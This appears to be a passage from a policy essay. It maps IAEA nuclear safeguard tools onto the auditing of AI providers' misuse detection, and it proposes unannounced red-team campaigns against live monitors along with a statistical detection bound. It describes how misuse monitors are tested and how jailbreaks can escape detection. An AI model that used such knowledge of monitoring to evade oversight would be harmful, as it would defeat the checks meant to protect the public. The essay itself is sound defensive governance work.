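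| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Use for checking a detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, research and company announcements about AI | High | Could reveal jailbreaks or incidents that a provider left out |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish red-team results, known misuse and outside audits | Medium | Gives the needed figures, but relies on the company's honesty |
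| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | Very little |

The last column is an assessment for this purpose and does not come from Krawec, who focuses mainly on how companies develop models and use computing power. She rates the database highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The hardware list would need a central body with the power to demand it.

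None of the three would measure a detection probability directly, but they could help check one. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing a state's declarations with the results of inspections and with other information. For an AI provider, this would mean comparing its published figures with tests by outsiders and with public reports of misuse. If a provider reported that no test campaign had escaped detection, while a jailbreak had been circulating on a forum for three months, an auditor would know to investigate the discrepancy.

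AI misuse detection lacks an equivalent of IAEA inspection. A government institute such as AISI is a natural candidate for the inspector, since it already tests companies' models and can employ weapons experts. Private auditors could add capacity, but a provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can drop one that finds too many problems. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and charging the provider for the work.

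The inspector could run test campaigns on the live service without warning the staff who review alarms. Like a short-notice inspection of a nuclear plant, this would test the whole system under normal conditions, including whether reviewers recognise a suspicious account and act before the deadline. One senior person at the provider would have to know about the tests, so that staff did not report a tester to the police. The testers could use harmless topics that the monitors had been set to treat as dangerous, but this would make the test less realistic.

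An inspector running about five campaigns a month would complete 60 in a year. That would be enough to support a 95% detection probability if none escaped detection and the service had not changed much. The inspector could keep the methods confidential and publish the number of campaigns, the number of separate teams, the number of escapes and the versions of the model tested. Readers could then calculate the lower bound on the detection probability themselves.
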